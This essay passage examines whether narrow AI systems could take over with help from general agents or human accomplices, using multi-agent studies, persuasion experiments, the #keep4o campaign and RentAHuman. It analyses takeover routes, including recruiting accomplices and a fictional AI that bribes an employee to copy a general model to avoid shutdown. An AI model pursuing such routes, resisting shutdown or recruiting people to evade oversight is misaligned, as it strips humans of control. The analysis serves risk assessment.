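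Systems can fall between narrow and general, since breadth is a matter of degree. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might emerge without a central coordinator, as agents borrow or buy skills from one another. Agents in such a market could try many solutions at once, much as a virus population does, and this would work best where failures did little harm. Each agent would still have to know roughly which skills it needed.

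If Drexler is right that managers need only a limited part of their specialists' knowledge, a general system of ordinary ability could coordinate specialists that are superhuman in their own fields. Together, they might be far more capable than the coordinator or any specialist alone.

### A refused lab order

Suppose a company has an AI model that only designs proteins. A coordinating program gives it the requirements for a washing-powder ingredient, chooses one of its designs and orders a sample from a laboratory. The laboratory refuses the order. The design model can only respond by producing another design, even though nothing was wrong with the first one.

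If the coordinator is a fixed script, its programmers will have prepared it for some refusals. It might correct a badly formatted address or resend an order that timed out. But suppose the laboratory has just started to require a signature from the customer's safety officer. The script has no instruction for this, so it may keep resending the order, or ask for a new design that the laboratory will refuse for the same reason. Even a script that could handle nine refusals in ten would usually fail before the end, like the lone narrow system in the earlier worked example.

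A language-model agent in the same role could read the refusal, identify the missing signature and ask the safety officer to review the order. The design model's narrowness would not matter then, because the general model would do all the improvising. The agent could still deal with refusals without the design model, though it would have nothing good to order, whereas the design model alone could not even detect that the laboratory had refused.

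Here the refusal serves its purpose because a responsible person checks the order. A hostile agent could understand the refusal equally well but would not want anyone to check. Understanding the refusal would not get the agent a signature, and the agent's success would depend on how careful the laboratory was and whether people helped.

### How teams of agents fail

Teams of AI agents have so far often failed when handing work to one another, even when every member is a language model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues of seven popular frameworks for building such teams. On more than 200 tasks, the teams often did little better than a single agent. About 42 percent of the failures came from badly specified tasks and roles, and about 37 percent from agents misunderstanding one another or not passing on information. Most of the rest came from poorly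 checked results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later finding that a single agent with the same tools and information often does as well as a team or better, at much lower cost.

How much coordination helps agents depends heavily on the kind of task. According to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), Google Research tested 180 configurations of agents and found that coordination improved performance by up to 80.9 percent on tasks that split into parallel parts, but reduced it by 39 to 70 percent on tasks that required reasoning in sequence. A takeover attempt would include both kinds of work. Agents can easily divide up a search of thousands of networks for flaws, but they usually can't divide up the work of recovering from a failed plan, because each step depends on the result of the last.

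Pitre and colleagues studied recovery more directly by comparing 3,211 failed discussions with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at about 35 percent. The groups failed to recover from a mistake in 94 percent of the failed discussions and 37 percent of the successful ones. A misunderstanding of the question persisted in 60 percent of the failed discussions and 8 percent of the successful ones. Groups of copies of one model had fewer communication failures but more recovery failures, perhaps because the copies shared blind spots. But the models were fairly small and mostly debated a shared question instead of dividing up a project, so these results may not apply to teams of the best models.

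Stronger models have coordination problems too. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes how a team of writers and coders can have a combination of skills that no single member has. But it reports that OpenAI researchers, who have run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, still find productive coordination difficult. During training, the agents easily fall into working independently instead of dividing the work.

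Some of these weaknesses depend on how people arrange the team. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams that passed work along a chain or through a hierarchy completed only about 3 percent of their tasks. Teams with a flat structure completed 53 percent, because information lost on one route could still arrive by another. Better arrangements may therefore remove many of the failures, just as a better harness tripled one model's score on unfamiliar games. In the same experiment, 21 percent of failures gave no immediate sign, which would make them hard for a team to correct.

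Both sides of a conflict can also attack the links between agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another result in which malicious content in shared files reached 60 to 80 percent of the agents over up to eight handoffs. People defending themselves against a hostile composite system might mislead most of its agents by deceiving one of them. A hostile system could use the same method against agents working for people.

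### Judging systems one at a time

Tomašev and colleagues observe that most methods for making AI safe assume a single powerful system. Tests of single systems can miss what a combination will do. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions between controllers can cause accidents even when each controller works as designed. CaMeL, a design that protects an agent from malicious instructions, offers a safety guarantee for each agent, but according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* the guarantee does not cover one agent calling another as a tool.

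A protein-design model might pass a safety test because it cannot make plans, and a language-model agent might pass because it cannot design proteins, but neither result shows whether the two are safe together. Proposals to make AI safe by keeping each system narrow therefore also have to control what the systems connect to. Bengio and colleagues claim only that a narrow system could not escape human control by itself. Aguirre's proposal for Tool AI deals with the problem better because it requires human control of the whole composite system.

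Nobody could test every combination of systems, since a hundred systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring networks of agents, particularly for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily with one another. They also propose separating markets for AI agents from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and having people check the agents' outputs before they affect the outside world.

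Such monitoring would be difficult if the agents belonged to many companies. It would be easier to start by testing general models together with the specialised tools they are likely to use. These combinations are also more urgent to test than groups of only narrow systems, because a specialist becomes much more adaptable when a general system directs it.

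## Human accomplices who supply the missing breadth

A person can direct a specialised AI system just as a general system can. Almost anyone can read an unexpected refusal letter, work out what is missing and phone another supplier. Critics of the objection therefore also reply that a narrow system doesn't need to improvise if people will improvise for it. Engineers already do this when they repair driverless cars and military drones. In the earlier worked example, outside help raised a narrow system's chance of success from 12 to 67 percent. But those engineers approve of the work they are doing, and the reply works only if people will also give help that brings an AI system closer to control.

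Human accomplices may help knowingly, for pay, or because they have been deceived. Some are users who direct the system for their own ends. Others are people the system has persuaded or paid. The rest are institutions that follow the system's advice by habit, without anyone deciding to give it power.

### People who use the system for their own ends

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that combine advanced abilities with planning and strategic awareness. A critic can answer that the AI system needs only the advanced abilities, because a person can supply the rest. One version of this argument adapts Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Here the system is a "planning zombie", superb at carrying out tasks but with no strategy of its own. An ambitious person writes its plans step by step,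 makes the decisions that take strategic judgement and hides what the system is doing. He runs it on a larger scale as his power grows, and everyone else still loses control of the future or dies.

In a more realistic case, an intelligence agency has an AI system that is extraordinarily good at breaking into networks and manipulating people. Officials decide when it should attack, when it should hide and how to respond to countermeasures. If the defenders switched to couriers, the officials could find out and send someone to bribe one, so the AI system would never need any information about couriers.

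Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, shows this division of labour on a small scale. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm had no goals or strategy, while people spent years gathering intelligence, planning and coordinating the attack. This is good evidence that a state will build a specialised weapon and supply everything the weapon lacks. It is only weak evidence about takeover, because the operation had one limited aim and its planners remained in charge.

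An obvious complaint is that the person and the AI system together form one agent with all the properties Carlsmith describes. Defenders of the argument reply that it still matters where the planning happens. Governments can restrain a human strategist with laws, police and controls on access, whereas preventing an AI system from developing dangerous plans is a technical problem. A human strategist also has to communicate with the system, which leaves traces that investigators might find. One person can direct only so many AI systems at once. These differences are real, and two of them make a human-directed attempt easier to stop, but they mostly concern how to prevent a disaster. They don't answer the complaint, because the person's generality makes the combined system general.

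Unlike a narrow system, the planning zombie may also have many skills, but it has no strategy. Defenders of the argument stress that advanced AI could be excellent at research, persuasion and warfare at once. A strategist whose AI system could only break into networks would have to find the other skills elsewhere, probably by hiring people.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the users who could do the most damage. They think leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage a coup with AI, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. The summary from Forethought, the research organisation that published their work, lists three risk factors: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few people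 could gain exclusive access to abilities useful for a coup, such as weapons development and cyberattack.

Exclusive access is the risk that fits narrow systems best. A loyal AI workforce would have to be much broader, because its purpose is to replace people. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse. A plotter with a superhuman hacking program would still need most of them, though a general AI workforce might remove that need.

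If the plotters succeeded and their AI systems kept obeying them, people would have taken over, not AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the attempt would still make it very easy for hostile AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI systems to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to control those systems. This seems right about general systems. A narrow system might sabotage the coup, but it could not run the country afterwards.

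Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. Most of these measures would be useful even if every AI system were narrow, because they limit what a few people can do with AI.

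### People the system recruits

A system that found its own helpers would be a better counterexample to the objection, since no human strategist would be in charge. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that an AI system could become very persuasive without general intelligence. Its examples include recommendation algorithms that select people's news, chatbots that their owners retrain to promote an ideology, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and suggest what to say next. Such a program could learn which approach works on which kind of person from millions of conversations, more practice than any human persuader gets. Persuasion is therefore a good candidate for what Ngo described as training directly on a task with plentiful data.

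Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that societies would become only somewhat worse at reasoning together. He worried most that followers of an ideology would use the tools on themselves and on outsiders, which might leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies.

The essay's subtitle asked about "AI takeover without AGI or agency". Its author later called that wording a mistake, though he still thought it might cover a strange borderline case. Suppose some people jokingly set a persuasion tool to make its users want paperclips, tried it on themselves, and then kept using it so that they would never stop wanting paperclips. If they went on to conquer the world, an AI system would in a sense have caused the conquest, although people had done all the planning. He thought this story very unrealistic, but expected many people to use such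 tools to become more devoted to beliefs they already held. By the definition used here, neither case is an AI takeover, because people would hold the power and no AI system would be steering towards it. The essay supports the claim that persuasion can be a narrow skill, but gives little support to the claim that a narrow persuader could take over.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story that comes closer. It is one of several about how AI could lead to the deaths of nearly all humans, offered as possibilities to avoid, not as predictions. In this story, people distrust general systems and confine them to special facilities, but let narrow systems act freely in public. One narrow system, which produces entertainment for a social media company, has learned to imitate people and has picked up something like a desire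 to survive. After obtaining robots from a robotics company as a publicity stunt, it works out that people might shut it down and that it needs more skills to prevent this.

The social media system picks an impressionable employee at a company that has a general system, and sends a robot to bribe him with a bag of cash. He accepts, partly because he fears what will happen if he refuses, and copies the general system for the social media system. The copy then agrees to a request to take over the internet and give the social media system general abilities.

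The employee in this story supplies access to a general system rather than supplying the breadth himself, so the story combines a human accomplice with the route through partners and successors. He also has to be disloyal to his employer only once, because it no longer matters whether he regrets it after he has made the copy.

The social media system is the weak point in the story. It negotiates with a company, reasons about threats to its own survival, chooses a person to bribe and starts up unfamiliar software, all without retraining. By the definition used here, it was probably general before it got hold of the copy. The story works better as a warning against calling a system narrow because of its job than as a warning about systems that really are narrow.

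### How persuasive AI systems are

Several large experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people in text conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers also tried to make a small open model more persuasive by having it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the reply it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching or exceeding the effect of a much larger version of GPT-4o.

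The result suggests that developers can train persuasion as a speciality without using the largest models. But the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, and even the small model could discuss hundreds of subjects. The experiment didn't include a persuader as narrow as a Go program.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled people, who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and prepared for them. Some returned for a second study after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

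| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

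The effects faded, however. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on willingness to donate. An accomplice who had to stay committed for a year would therefore probably need repeated contact with the system, or some other reason to stay loyal.

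Changing people's opinions may also be the wrong skill for recruiting them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to consider signing real petitions. Conversations with AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI system looking for accomplices might therefore do better to search for sympathisers than to try to convert opponents.

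Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, while helping an AI system escape could lead to prison. The experiments also paid people to take part, so they don't show how easily AI can get someone's attention. They are good evidence that AI has a strong advantage in persuasive conversation once it has that attention, but weak evidence that it could recruit people for anything dangerous.

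An AI system could make up for a low success rate in recruiting accomplices by approaching enormous numbers of people, but more people would also report it. If it approached 100 million people, and one in 100,000 agreed to help while one in 100 reported the approach, it would gain 1,000 accomplices and cause a million reports. To avoid so many reports, it would have to choose its targets well, perhaps from people who were already fond of it.

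### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o gained human defenders without any known attempt to recruit them. OpenAI removed this general language model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X with the protest hashtag #keep4o from between August 2025 and March 2026.

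In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from nine days around the first removal of GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, while 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One student complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users.

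The supporters found new methods when the old ones failed. They began with petitions and testimonials. Before the final retirement, some were building their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In October 2026, eight months after the retirement, a supporter published a proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, according to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). If OpenAI agreed, anyone with suitable computers could run copies, and nobody could recall them.

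A model's supporters kept looking for ways around its retirement, although the model had not managed them or given them a plan. This is the closest real case to people improvising on an AI system's behalf. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely different GPT models respond to vulnerable users, mentions a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

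But the supporters wanted to keep using a product they liked, which is very different from wanting it to have power over other people. They also lost, except for the reprieve in 2025. OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may be too small to influence a company, but it is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and a secret plan might need only a handful of them. Their skills would matter more than their number. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how AI could gain power through people, commented that the most useful accomplices would be engineers and security experts, who seem less likely than others to become attached to a chatbot, though this is only one person's impression.

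### Hiring people by the task

An AI system can use money to recruit people who feel no attachment to it. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for tasks that need a body or a human identity. An agent can post a task, choose a worker and pay through the site without using a web browser. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, although a person may have been directing it. The median pay was $25 per worker.

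Workers could not reliably tell whether their employer was a person, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had posted through software. They also did not learn what the task was for. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings for help with fraudulent accounts, impersonation and getting past security checks. They found clear evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting in ways their owners had not approved.

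The market was much better at attracting applicants than at getting work done. The 303 listings drew 50,953 applications, but 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no record of a worker filling a place. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

Later figures suggest that AI agents were still minor employers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine task listings on 31 May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and these came from 20 account names. More than half of the 779 had been cancelled by the time of the search. Two competing sites were almost empty.

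The listings do show how an employer without a body can check work. About 37 percent required a photograph as proof, and 27 percent required a video. An AI agent could use such evidence to confirm that someone had delivered a parcel. But a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep wouldn't show why the recipient refused to sign for it. The agent would have to ask the worker, understand the answer and decide what to do next, so it would still face the problem of characterising an obstacle.

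### Institutions that follow advice by habit

An institution can give an AI system influence without meaning to. Suppose a central bank has used a program to set interest rates for twenty years, and its committee has approved every recommendation for as long as anyone can remember. If a new kind of payment disrupted the program's forecasts, the bank's economists would adjust the data, rewrite the rules around the program and explain the changes to the public. The program would keep its influence even though it could not detect the problem.

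Critch and Tsimerman imagine a similar habit in politics, where AI advisers become better than people at weighing policies and winning debates, and politicians all but promise voters that they will act as a "rubber stamp". The economy improves, and some countries eventually let AI systems hold office. In another of their stories, companies run by general AI systems do so well that people leave more and more decisions to them without checking. In both cases people defer because the advice works, so nobody has to deceive them.

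However, these advisers are general. The central bank's program would control only interest rates, and only while the committee kept approving its recommendations. Many narrow programs across different institutions could together decide a great deal, as in a gradual handover. But they would not be working towards a common goal, and the people adapting each institution would be serving that institution's purposes.

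Habit can still make a narrow system hard to overrule. In a story about war, Critch and Tsimerman describe national leaders who show toughness by programming drone fleets to attack automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. One attack triggers another, and leaders who want to stop find it technically difficult and politically embarrassing. The fighting kills almost everyone. Like a nuclear war started by a narrow system, this would be a catastrophe but not a takeover.

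### Skill, loyalty and time

Defenders of the objection can say that a human strategist, not the AI, would be taking over, that managing people is a broad skill, and that accomplices betray plans, reveal them or have too little time. How much each point matters depends on the accomplice.

| Accomplice | The person takes over, not the AI | Managing people takes breadth | Helpers defect, leak or lack time |
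|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Serious problem | Little problem, because the user manages | Serious if the user needs many helpers |
| Recruits | Little problem | Serious problem | Serious, except for a single irreversible act |
| Institutions | Little problem | Little problem | Little problem while the advice works |

Recruiting accomplices looks harder for a narrow system than persuading people. The system has to recognise that it needs help, find a suitable person, and notice when that person is lying. A program that was only good at changing opinions could not work out whose opinions to change. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a takeover by persuasion, but its AI system also plans far ahead.

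A devoted accomplice could solve much of this problem. A hired worker needs instructions for each task, but someone committed to keeping a system running can plan the work themselves, including whom else to recruit. GPT-4o's supporters organised themselves in this way. A narrow AI system that is good at persuasion might therefore need to win over only one capable person, through luck or skill, who would then manage everyone else. But the more decisions that person made, the less clear it would be that the AI system was the one gaining power.

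Secrecy limits how much human accomplices can improvise. People who don't know the purpose of their tasks can't reveal it, but they also can't find another way to achieve it when a task fails, so the system has to do the improvising itself. Accomplices who know the purpose can improvise, but they can also go to the police.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI system could spread its risk by supporting many ambitious people and concentrating on those who made progress, much as dictators have risen by persistence as well as luck. The essay replies to a friend's view that societies notice and resist new ways of gaining power. If the system backed 100 people, each with an independent 2 percent chance of taking over a country, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87 percent. But if each also had an independent 2 percent chance of exposing the system, the chance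 of exposure would also be about 87 percent. Backing many people therefore helps only if success is more likely than exposure or comes sooner.

Gaining power might not be enough either. A reader of the essay asked what an extremely persuasive AI system would do with power if it could not run civilisation without people. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could do people's jobs, and then take over. This plan requires machines broad enough to replace people, and until they were built the system would depend on accomplices who could change their minds and whose successors might never have agreed to help.

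A person can also answer only so many questions a day, so a system that needed human advice about every obstacle would lose much of its speed, as Waymo's cars did when too many requested help at once. This isn't a problem for an employee who copies a general system, because the job takes an afternoon. Institutions mostly avoid it too, since they have staff to spare and can replace those who leave, and their staff have no secret plot to betray. But staff who adapt an institution around a program can also remove the program, and they would have a strong reason to do so once its advice began to hurt them.
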